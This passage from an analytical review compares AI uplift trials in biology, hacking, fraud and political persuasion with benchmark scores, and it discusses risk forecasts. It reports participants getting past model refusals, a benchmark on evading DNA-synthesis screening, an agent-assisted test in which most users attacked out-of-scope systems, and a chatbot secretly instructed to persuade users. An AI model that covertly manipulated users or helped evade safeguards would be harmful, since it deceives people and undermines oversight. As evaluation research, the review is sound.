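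The ratio is easy to understand but can mislead in small trials. One success in ten with the model and none in ten without it gives an infinite ratio, though chance could easily explain the result. A high success rate in the control group also limits how large the ratio can be. If more than 20 percent of that group succeeds, a fivefold increase is impossible, however dangerous the model is. Reporting the difference as well would avoid both problems.

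They consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm, so they want a 95 percent chance of detecting the smallest increase that would matter, for example a fivefold one. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed unaided, that takes about 55 people in each group. If only 1 percent do, it takes about 470. They also warn that strict corrections such as Bonferroni, which Amazon used, can hide real risks. By contrast, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, which reduces false alarms but would require about 70 percent more participants for the same power.

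The disagreement matters less if researchers report the range of effects their data allow. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, instead of treating "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. By that standard, the Active Site trial was more informative than its low power suggests. The 95 percent interval for its main ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial could exclude a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

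Choosing a safe substitute for a dangerous task is harder. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest rating tasks on features such as the expertise they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. Researchers can run this check only on safe tasks, so they would have to assume that the pattern extends to dangerous ones. The paper also gives two different standards for a substitute. In the main text, it must explain a quarter of the variation in results, but in the appendix it needs only a correlation of 0.25, which explains about 6 percent.

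### Cost and timing

Luca Righetti, a senior author on the Active Site trial, describes the trial's practical limits in an essay for METR. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models launched while it ran. Participants gained access to one of them, GPT-5, with about two weeks left, so the trial measured the effect of a changing set of models.

Righetti considers the shortage of skilled staff, especially people who can organise a laboratory study, a bigger obstacle than money. He estimates that one leading virology benchmark cost $0.4 million and another biology benchmark $2.9 million, and that most of a trial's costs stay the same if researchers add another model. Trials of whether AI helps expert teams would be even harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

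Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so there isn't time for a trial this long before every release. Righetti proposes running one about every six months and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies rely on in between. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest using past trials to forecast a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running a new trial when the forecast exceeds a set limit.

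Righetti's schedule works only if the company can correct a mistake. If a trial finds unexpected uplift from a model that runs on the company's own servers, the company can tighten the safeguards. A company can't recall an open-weight model such as Beam, so the trial would have to come before the release.

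## Do high benchmark scores mean that people can do more?

In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. If a chatbot can answer these questions better than specialists, an untrained person might be able to do a specialist's work by following its advice. Several research groups have since tested this by giving people access to models. Their results range from no detectable help to a more than threefold gain in accuracy.

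The 94 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds. Each VCT question lists several statements and gives credit only for picking out exactly the true ones. The experts averaged only 22 percent, so o3 outscored virologists who mostly got the questions wrong. Choosing from a list is also easier than answering unprompted. Batalis (2026), a biochemist at CSET, gives the example in *What Did We Actually Measure?* of naming the capital of Laos, which is much easier with four cities to choose from. Batalis adds that a model's ability to find errors planted in published protocols is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

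RAND and OpenAI ran early trials of this kind in 2024, and neither found a statistically significant benefit from using a model. The models they tested are long out of date.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues ran the largest test of whether benchmark knowledge carries over to physical work, a trial of 153 novices. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks, 76 participants could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Participants received a goal for each task but no teaching, and had to work out by themselves which method to use and which materials to ask for.

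The three core tasks represent the main stages of building a virus from scratch, though the virus in the trial was harmless. Active Site reports the success rates for these and two supporting tasks.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
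| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row is weak evidence that models don't help, because only nine people succeeded, four with models and five without. Two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

Those nine people were probably also unusually able. Only participants who had grown cells could go on to make the virus. If success at making the virus were unrelated to success at assembling DNA, the rates in the table imply that about 3 percent of the model group and 2 percent of the internet group would have finished all three tasks. The actual rates were roughly twice as high in the model group and three times as high in the internet group. A few people seem to have been good at everything, and the comparison depends heavily on how many of them ended up in each group by chance. The trial had about a one in four chance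 of missing even a tripling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues got a more sensitive estimate by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that a novice with AI models was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them (95 percent interval 0.74 to 2.62). They added this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance, but it is still the best single summary of the data. Models of that date probably helped novices modestly and are unlikely to have raised their chance of success much more than 2.6-fold, but the data are also compatible with no benefit.

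The model group also made more partial progress. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, that group had a higher completion rate on all but one. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because every step involves the same people, and a group that leads early tends to stay ahead. People with models also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models managed this task, compared with 63 percent of the others. That difference is statistically significant, but it is one of many comparisons, and leaving out people who missed sessions undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

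### Practical skill or bad advice?

A common explanation for the small effect is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by doing a task and can't easily get from text. This explanation fits only some of the results. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any model, perhaps because they needed to see the techniques. But Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be hard because it takes tacit knowledge, and more than half of the internet group managed it. The model group did worse only at assembling DNA, which begins with a choice that people can make entirely on a computer.

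Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined that choice in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* Their team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reviewed the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Sixty of the 77 people asked for materials for the task, and the original analysis credited 56 of them with asking for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

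However, many of the 56 had asked for the right materials along with others. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four combined the right materials with the wrong method. The other 29 were in a position to succeed at the hands-on stage. The 12 successes are 41 percent of those 29, but only 21 percent of the 56.

Rodriguez and colleagues say the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41 percent. It could be lower, because people who chose the wrong materials might have failed at the next stage anyway. The 29 who chose correctly were probably more capable than the rest, so the others would have done worse on average even with the right materials.

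The transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice. This doesn't show that the advice caused mistakes people would otherwise have avoided, because the new figures cover only the model group, and the internet group did about equally well at the task. But it does mean that many novices failed at a point where better advice would have helped them. Although a model can't supply manual skill, its advice can improve, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and cope better with poorly worded requests. They expect trials with these models to find more uplift, though nobody appears to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial yet.

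SecureBio helped create the VCT, so it is not neutral. A week before the reanalysis, its site published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), which argues that laboratory inexperience is a weak defence against misuse. But the count of who used what comes from the participants' notebooks and doesn't depend on that view.

VCT scores gave little reason to expect this failure. Experts write benchmark questions and include the right technical terms and the relevant details. Hong and colleagues point out that novices may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. A long procedure also requires every decision to be right, while a benchmark score is an average over separate questions. If a model is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will get ten decisions in a row right only about 35 percent of the time.

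### Large gains on written questions

The largest gains so far come from a trial that used benchmarks as its tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight biology benchmarks. Some worked with several leading models and others with internet search alone. They worked for up to 13 hours on the longest tasks. The novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. On the VCT they averaged 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without models and 22.2 percent for experts.

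In the paper, novices' accuracy rose from about 5 percent without models to just over 17 percent with them, or roughly 3.4 times. The paper's headline figure, "4.16 times as accurate" (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87), is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of right answers. The gain is still far larger than the laboratory trial's estimate, but even with models the novices got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong.

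These results also come from few people. Ten participants, none with a science background, did the six question-and-answer benchmarks. They alternated between working with and without models, so which questions each person answered with a model was not randomized. The other 47 did longer programming and design tasks, usually one each, and were randomly assigned to work with or without a model. Flaws in the assignment are unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one on the VCT, but results from ten people are weak evidence of how much novices in general would gain.

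The novices' lead over the experts may partly reflect extra time. Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time.

On the eighth benchmark, a virology design task, novices scored 53.4 percent with models and 58.2 percent without. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models made no difference here because everyone had been given the key scientific paper and nobody had to search for it. If so, much of the help that models gave elsewhere was in finding the right information. This evidence is weak because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

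Models may give people little help with some computer tasks, as well as with laboratory work. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute with 157 people, half of whom had AI models. Participants worked entirely on computers but had to carry out simulated attacks from beginning to end. Most of the estimated effects were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without a model.

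On the easiest attack, models raised the success rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for people with technical skills. Novices gained most in the opening stages. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" because models seemed to give people enough basic skill, or motivation, to get started. In the biology trial, too, people with models got further but seldom finished. The length of a task may therefore matter more than whether it involves physical work.

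The two computer-based trials seem to differ on how much safeguards hindered participants. In the hacking trial, half of the participants with models met refusals, and 40 percent of those people had to follow up at least three times. Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that 89.6 percent of participants had little difficulty getting past safeguards. According to the body of the paper, these participants gave no indication of difficulty, so some may have met refusals without mentioning them.

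### What trained scientists gain

People with scientific training can ask better questions and catch more of a model's mistakes. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a plan for a difficult but published virology procedure. Graders checked each plan for 18 errors, any of which would make the procedure fail.

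| Who wrote the plan | Number of plans | Average critical errors (of 18) |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better plans than six colleagues who had only the internet, so the model helped people who already knew a good deal of biology. But none of the biologists with the model produced a complete plan. Anthropic had decided in advance that an average below 1.8 critical errors would be notable, and their plans averaged 4.3.

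The trial is also one of the few that compare successive models on the same task, and the improvement was not steady. Biologists using Opus 4.6 did worse than an earlier group using the previous model. The earlier group could spread its work over four days instead of three, which may have helped. But with only ten people in each group, chance is an equally good explanation.

Two months later, Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 described a trial that the company considered its strongest sign that a model could replace rare expertise. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI models, designed a defence against an engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist outscored all three teams with one. The teams had 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken 40 to 95 working days without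 AI tools.

The ranking is weak evidence because there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. More importantly, every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how far apart specialists and generalists would have been without it. Graders estimated the time saved using their own judgement, without a comparison team that worked unaided.

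When the company repeated the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, the specialists did slightly better. According to Anthropic, graders still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Together, the two rounds make it plausible that a model can make up for much of the specialist knowledge a person lacks on a written design task. No one has tested the designs in a laboratory or a field.

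The June card also reports a trial in which seven PhD chemists had Mythos 5 and a control group of three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift but doesn't give the scores. In a separate trial, five teams all used the model to plan biological attacks, and none produced a plan without critical gaps. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* makes a much stronger claim about Fable 5, the public version of the same model. It states that the company's assessments show the model could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. The small trials in the card are consistent with this claim but don't establish it. In an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR encouraged the company to scale up its evaluations with people.

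### The model alone and the model with a person

In the virology trial, Mythos Preview alone wrote plans about as good as those it wrote with trained biologists. On several of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, models did much better alone than with novices. The gap can be even wider when people have to describe the problem themselves.

Medicine provides the clearest case. Andrew Bean, Rebecca Payne and others at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial with 1,298 people in Britain. Participants read a description of a medical problem, then had to name a condition that might explain it and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a family doctor. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they normally would.

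When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and the right course of action 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 percent and less than 44.2 percent of the time, no better than the control group. In their conversations, users often left out symptoms that the model needed. When a model did mention the right condition, usually among several others, many users didn't choose it. Neither the models' scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another AI model played the patient predicted these failures.

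The table puts the comparisons side by side. Higher is better except in the last row.

| Task | People with a model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench, questions on laboratory research (Zhang and colleagues) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Questions on human pathogens (Zhang and colleagues) | 41.3% | 41.1% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, hard academic questions (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.8% | 21.1% (best model) |
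| Naming a relevant medical condition (Oxford) | under 34.5% | 94.9% |
| Critical errors in a virology plan (Anthropic) | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Humanity's Last Exam is the only benchmark on which people working with models clearly did better than the models alone. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to working back and forth with a model on open-ended questions. Internet access could also explain it. Participants could search online, whereas the models working alone answered each question directly. Some participants found the exam's questions posted in full online, so the researchers stopped collecting data on it early.

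Although people using models scored lower than the models alone, a determined user could get close to the model's score on a written test by pasting in the questions and copying out the answers. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better. The Oxford participants couldn't rely on this if they left out a symptom they didn't think was important. In the laboratory trial, deferring to a model that recommended the wrong materials would have led to failure. Deferring to a model helps only on tasks where it is usually right, and novices often can't tell which tasks those are.

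### Which way a score misleads

A benchmark is likely to overstate the help people get when the test supplies information that a real user would have to work out, or when it scores answers separately but the real task requires a long run of correct ones. Both conditions applied in the laboratory trial, and the Oxford trial shows that the first is enough on its own. Anthropic writes that, in its experience, AI capabilities in real settings tend to lag behind performance on well-specified tests, so it gives less weight to impressive test results when it judges biological risk.

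Automatic scoring can overstate or understate what a model can do. One benchmark on Anthropic's list tests whether models can design DNA that would get past DNA suppliers' screening. Anthropic found that the scoring could pass designs that wouldn't work and reject some that might, and it plans to drop the benchmark. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data, because charts and images chosen for published papers may lack the ambiguity of daily laboratory work. These tasks should be closer to what a model would face as an assistant, but the benchmark still tests the model without a novice asking the questions.

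Benchmark scores can also understate how much a model helps people, which is easier to overlook. The VCT gives no credit for a nearly right answer, but such an answer can save someone days of reading. A benchmark question usually allows one attempt, while people in Zhang and colleagues' trial could spend hours comparing several models. Their answers improved with time on most of the benchmarks. Benchmarks also don't measure whether a model helps a beginner get started, which is where novices in the hacking trial gained most.

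Scores can also stop rising while models become more useful. Mythos Preview scored 0.57 on the VCT and Mythos 5 0.56, yet a panel of outside experts judged Mythos 5 more capable. Small changes to the test now affect scores as much as changes in the model do. Claude Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos 5 on the older version of the VCT (0.59 against 0.56) but lower on the updated version (0.55 against 0.59). Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful. All of these scores are more than twice the experts' average, so a company can no longer learn much from the VCT about which of its best models would help a person more.

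The user's skill affects how much a model helps but not the model's benchmark score. In tests of Mythos 5.1, people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. The same model can therefore give a trained biologist sound help and mislead a beginner. On the easiest hacking exercise, though, novices seem to have gained more than skilled participants, perhaps because the skilled participants already knew what the model could tell them. Which group gains more probably depends on whether a beginner can do the task once someone explains it.

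No published trial appears to have measured how much AI models help trained scientists with physical laboratory work. These scientists are best placed to notice a model's mistakes and carry out its good advice. The evidence on them is limited to written plans, while the laboratory evidence comes from novices using models from 2025.

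## Does measured uplift predict harm?

Even a large uplift in a trial wouldn't show how much extra harm to expect. Participants in the Active Site trial received laboratory materials from the organisers and didn't need to conceal their work. A real attacker has to obtain equipment without arousing suspicion, keep working for months and escape detection. Total harm also depends on how many people are motivated to try.

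A model can also change these conditions, for example by motivating novices to get started. Aguirre and colleagues thought this might have happened in RAND's hacking trial. If chatbots lead more people to start, harm could rise even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed. If they also shorten preparation, the police have less time to notice it.

The effect of a single step on total risk is easy to calculate if everything else stays the same:

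Risk afterwards ÷ risk before = 1 + f × (k − 1)

Here f is the share of today's risk that depends on the step, and k is the factor by which the success rate at that step rises. Suppose a quarter of the risk of a human-caused epidemic comes from novices who would have to do their own laboratory work, and the rest comes from laboratory accidents and trained people who don't need the help. If a model makes novices five times as likely to succeed, total risk becomes 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2 times what it was. The true increase would probably be smaller, because people who succeed only with a model's help are likely to do worse at the remaining steps.

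### What forecasters made of the laboratory trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues tried to connect the Active Site result to the risk of an epidemic. Before the results were known, they surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the Forecasting Research Institute. The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with models and 12 percent of those without would complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. Virologists were the least accurate, predicting 40 and 30 percent, while superforecasters predicted 16 and 8 percent.

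The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent.

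Parry and colleagues then asked what forecasters would think if a repeat of the trial with newer models found more uplift. The last column gives the result of the formula above, with a third of the risk depending on novices' laboratory skill.

| Novices who succeed with models (about 5% succeed without) | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 | Formula with f = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
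| 25% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The forecasters' answers were close to what we would expect if a third of the risk depended on this step. The close match may be partly luck, since the medians are small and rounded. Forecasters may also have reasoned that a model good enough to produce such results would help trained people too.

The survey records what informed people believe about the link between uplift and harm. No AI-assisted epidemic has occurred to test those beliefs, so the survey doesn't validate uplift as a predictor of harm. Even the outcome in 2028 will settle very little. Forecasts of 0.3 and 0.7 percent imply a 99.7 and 99.3 percent chance of no outbreak, so a year without one would fit both almost equally well. The middle half of the original forecasts ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range narrowed in the second round, but by then people had seen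 one another's answers, so their agreement isn't evidence of accuracy.

An earlier survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, gives another reason for caution. Its 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3 percent for the annual risk of a large human-caused epidemic, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did it by April 2025. Taken literally, these estimates imply that o3's result raised the risk fivefold. Yet the later panel, surveyed after that result, still gave a median of 0.3 percent. The two panels and their definitions of an outbreak differed somewhat, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a benchmark result can seem more alarming to experts as a hypothetical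 than after it happens.

The same experts thought that safeguards at other steps could cancel most of the effect of uplift. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25 percent. That estimate dropped to 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If they are right, the same measured uplift could lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how hard the materials are to get.

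### Novices or experts?

Most of the biological trials recruit people with little training. Gupta and colleagues based Amazon's threshold for concern on such novices, and Reflection AI says it chose a novice attacker for its Beam trial to convince the widest range of stakeholders. Critics think novices are the wrong group to focus on.

The case for focusing on novices rests on their numbers. Suppose one person in a million would try to cause an epidemic if it seemed possible. That would be 300 of 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 of the 200,000 people with biology doctorates. Adding a hundredth of a percentage point to each novice's chance of success would then add as much expected harm as adding 15 points to each expert's. This also means that trials could miss an uplift that matters, because no trial of 153 people, or even 15,000, could detect a change of a hundredth of a point.

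The case for focusing on experts is that they are closest to success. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees, and US investigators blamed the 2001 anthrax letters on a government biodefence researcher. An expert's attempt is also likely to do more damage. On this view, a model that can guide a beginner through a whole procedure has long been helping trained people past the one or two obstacles holding them back, so waiting for novices to succeed in a trial would delay the warning.

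People with some training may be the most worrying group. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology could gain more than novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that AI will matter in cyberwarfare mainly by relieving a shortage of expert labour.

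The two sides are partly answering different questions. Studies meant to give early warning should test people with partial training, who will probably succeed first. Estimating total harm requires knowing how many people of each kind would try, which no uplift study measures.

Evidence is also divided on who gains more from using AI for hacking. On the easiest attack in RAND's trial, novices seemed to gain more than technical users. But *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports the opposite pattern from a contest with 1,078 teams. Experienced teams that used AI agents did better than those that didn't, while weaker teams that used them did worse. RAND's evidence is better, although most of its estimates were not statistically significant. RAND assigned its participants to groups, whereas the contest compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958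 that didn't. Hack The Box, the company that published the contest results, also runs such contests as a business.

### Cybercrime

Criminals break into computers often enough for researchers to compare trial results with real attacks. The first difficulty is that trials go out of date quickly. In May 2026, RAND published a trial of chatbots from 2025, in which nearly all the participants failed the harder challenges after eight hours with a chatbot. A month later, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reported that Anthropic's agent Claude Code had solved each of the same challenges in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no knowledge of hacking. Nobody was defending the targets, though, and a real company may have staff who detect intruders and respond.

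Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested people working with an agent in a more recent trial, *Beyond Automation* (2026). They recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a network and report its weaknesses. They paired participants by experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours for the test.

| Measure | With the agent | Without |
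|---|---|---|
| Average score for weaknesses found | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Reached the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Attacked systems outside the permitted scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Working alone, the agent scored 76, more than the average person with its help, but it never got into the internal network. People reached that network more often with the agent's help than without it, by 50 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 24 to 76 points if the pairing is ignored. This is much stronger evidence of uplift than RAND's trial provides, at least for people who already have some experience with such work.

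Reports on real attacks agree with the trials in some respects. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Two-thirds used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Over the year, use shifted towards work inside networks that attackers had already entered, where the agent also made a large difference in the penetration test. Still, only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI to move deeper into a compromised network. The least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques and the most skilled about 20, which fits RAND's finding that agents now supply much of the skill.

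Data on breaches suggests that AI mostly speeds up familiar attacks. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) summarises the telecoms company's annual study of breaches. In the 2025 data, 31 percent of breaches began with a software flaw, more than began with stolen passwords for the first time, and attackers were using AI to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. According to TechTarget, fewer than 2.5 percent of AI-assisted actions in the study involved uncommon techniques. Familiar attacks can still do a great deal of harm, since ordinary techniques work on companies that haven't updated their software.

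The evidence conflicts most sharply for 2025. RAND's trial found that chatbots from that year gave little help in completing an attack, while the security company CrowdStrike reported that "AI-enabled adversaries" increased their attacks by 89 percent that year, as quoted in News Times' *AI related data breaches surging Verizon report says* (2026). Both could be right, because attackers who are no better at breaking in can still use AI to try more often. Attacks by AI-enabled groups could also rise without any increase in total attacks, if more groups start using AI. For example, if 100 groups each carry out ten attacks a year and the number using AI goes from 20 to 38, attacks by AI-enabled groups rise by 90 percent while the total stays at 1,000.

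Anthropic's figures have a similar weakness. The share of banned attackers that it rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous with AI's help, as the company suggests, but it may also be that more skilled attackers started using Claude, or that Anthropic got better at catching the skilled ones. The analysis covers only banned accounts with enough detail to assess, so it can't distinguish these explanations, and it doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

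### Fraud

Trials of AI-written phishing, fraudulent messages that try to get people to click a link or reveal a password, find large effects on the early steps of an attack. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which 54 percent of recipients clicked links in emails that AI had researched and written, compared with 12 percent for traditional phishing. Emails by human experts did about as well as the AI emails. In the user study in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people found AI-written messages less suspicious than real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) varied the workplace details in such messages, but it asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation rather than observing whether they clicked.

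AI may raise phishing losses by less than it raises clicks. If it multiplied clicks by 4.5 and nothing else changed, losses would also rise 4.5-fold. But spam filters may stop the extra messages, banks may block the payments, and criminals who already wrote good emails would gain little.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) has the best public figures on losses. Americans reported $20.9 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, up 26 percent from 2024. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million, or 4.3 percent. The average loss in those complaints was about $39,900, nearly double the overall average of $20,700. Average losses for each type of crime are weaker evidence that AI makes fraud more damaging than this gap is.

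| Type of crime | Average loss, all complaints | Average loss, AI mentioned | AI's share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $118,500 | $145,100 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $123,000 | $224,100 | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $44,700 | $33,900 | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $40,100 | $30,400 | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $1,100 | $12,800 | 4.8% |

(In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment.)

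Much of the overall difference comes from investment fraud, where losses are always large and which makes up 71 percent of the AI-related losses. Within investment fraud the gap is only 22 percent, and in two of the five categories the AI-related losses are smaller than usual. The phishing gap is very large, but people who lose a lot of money may be more likely to work out how it happened and mention AI.

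These records can't confirm or refute the results of the phishing trials. The $893 million counts losses in which a victim noticed or suspected AI, and criminals might have taken the same money without it. The true amount involving AI could be far higher, because a victim can't tell from a well-written email whether AI wrote it. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment fraud and more than $8 billion in all investment fraud shows that many victims don't recognise AI's role. That is plausible, but the gap would be the same if most of those frauds didn't use AI. AI's role in hacking is even harder to trace from complaints. Only 16 of 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and those 16 recorded no losses.

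The FBI's figures for AI begin in 2025, so there is no trend to examine yet. Older categories show that a trend could also mislead. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose about seventeenfold, from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. A jump this large suggests that the way people report or classify phishing also changed, so chatbots may not explain all of it.

### Political persuasion

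The most direct comparison between a trial and everyday use comes from research on persuasion. Earlier experiments found that a conversation with a chatbot could move political opinions by 10 percentage points or more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizable effects on whether people signed real petitions. But in most of this research, participants were paid to discuss a political topic with a chatbot trying to change their minds.

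In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built their own chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they randomly gave some participants a version with secret instructions. This version argued against the participant's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single conversation that openly tried to persuade them.

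The open conversation shifted opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, while eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted them by 0.034 (95 percent interval from about zero to 0.069). Support for a payment of $1,500 a month shifted by 21 percentage points after the open conversation and by 1 point after covert persuasion. A forecast based on the conventional open-conversation experiment would have been about ten times too high for covert persuasion in ordinary use.

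Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Four in ten people in the covert group never saw the topic mentioned, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions about the economy. Adjusting for this raises the estimated effect to 0.068 among those who did receive the arguments, still less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The covert arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on the subject per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversations. Their effect may also have worn off. Among people whose last opening for the topic came within a day of the final survey, the adjusted effect was 0.14, although these people were not a random group.

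The experiment could overstate what a company could do, because the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which opinions are easy to move. It could also understate it, because the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could train a model to be more persuasive. More forceful persuasion would have a downside for the company, since even these restrained arguments made users rate the chatbot as more biased and less worth recommending.

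Data from the 2026 US midterm elections measures activity more than influence. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a count of 220 AI-generated political advertisements worth more than $137 million, up from $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to place almost 100 fabricated stories in news outlets under the names of seven invented reporters. Neither figure shows whether anyone changed their mind. After the vote, Bode and Groome wrote in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) that fundamental questions about the technology's effectiveness remained open.

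Predicting harm from measured uplift also requires data on exposure, which companies can measure. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that about 0.5 percent of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These low rates limit how many votes a chatbot could change through conversation, but an effect of one percentage point could still decide a close election.

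## How have medicine and car safety checked their tests against outcomes?

Medical researchers have relied on indirect measurements for decades and have often checked them against what happened to patients. A trial that waits for strokes or deaths can take years, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead. They call such a stand-in a surrogate endpoint. AI companies use refusal rates in much the same way. Car-safety researchers use crash tests as their stand-in and have compared the results with deaths on the road.

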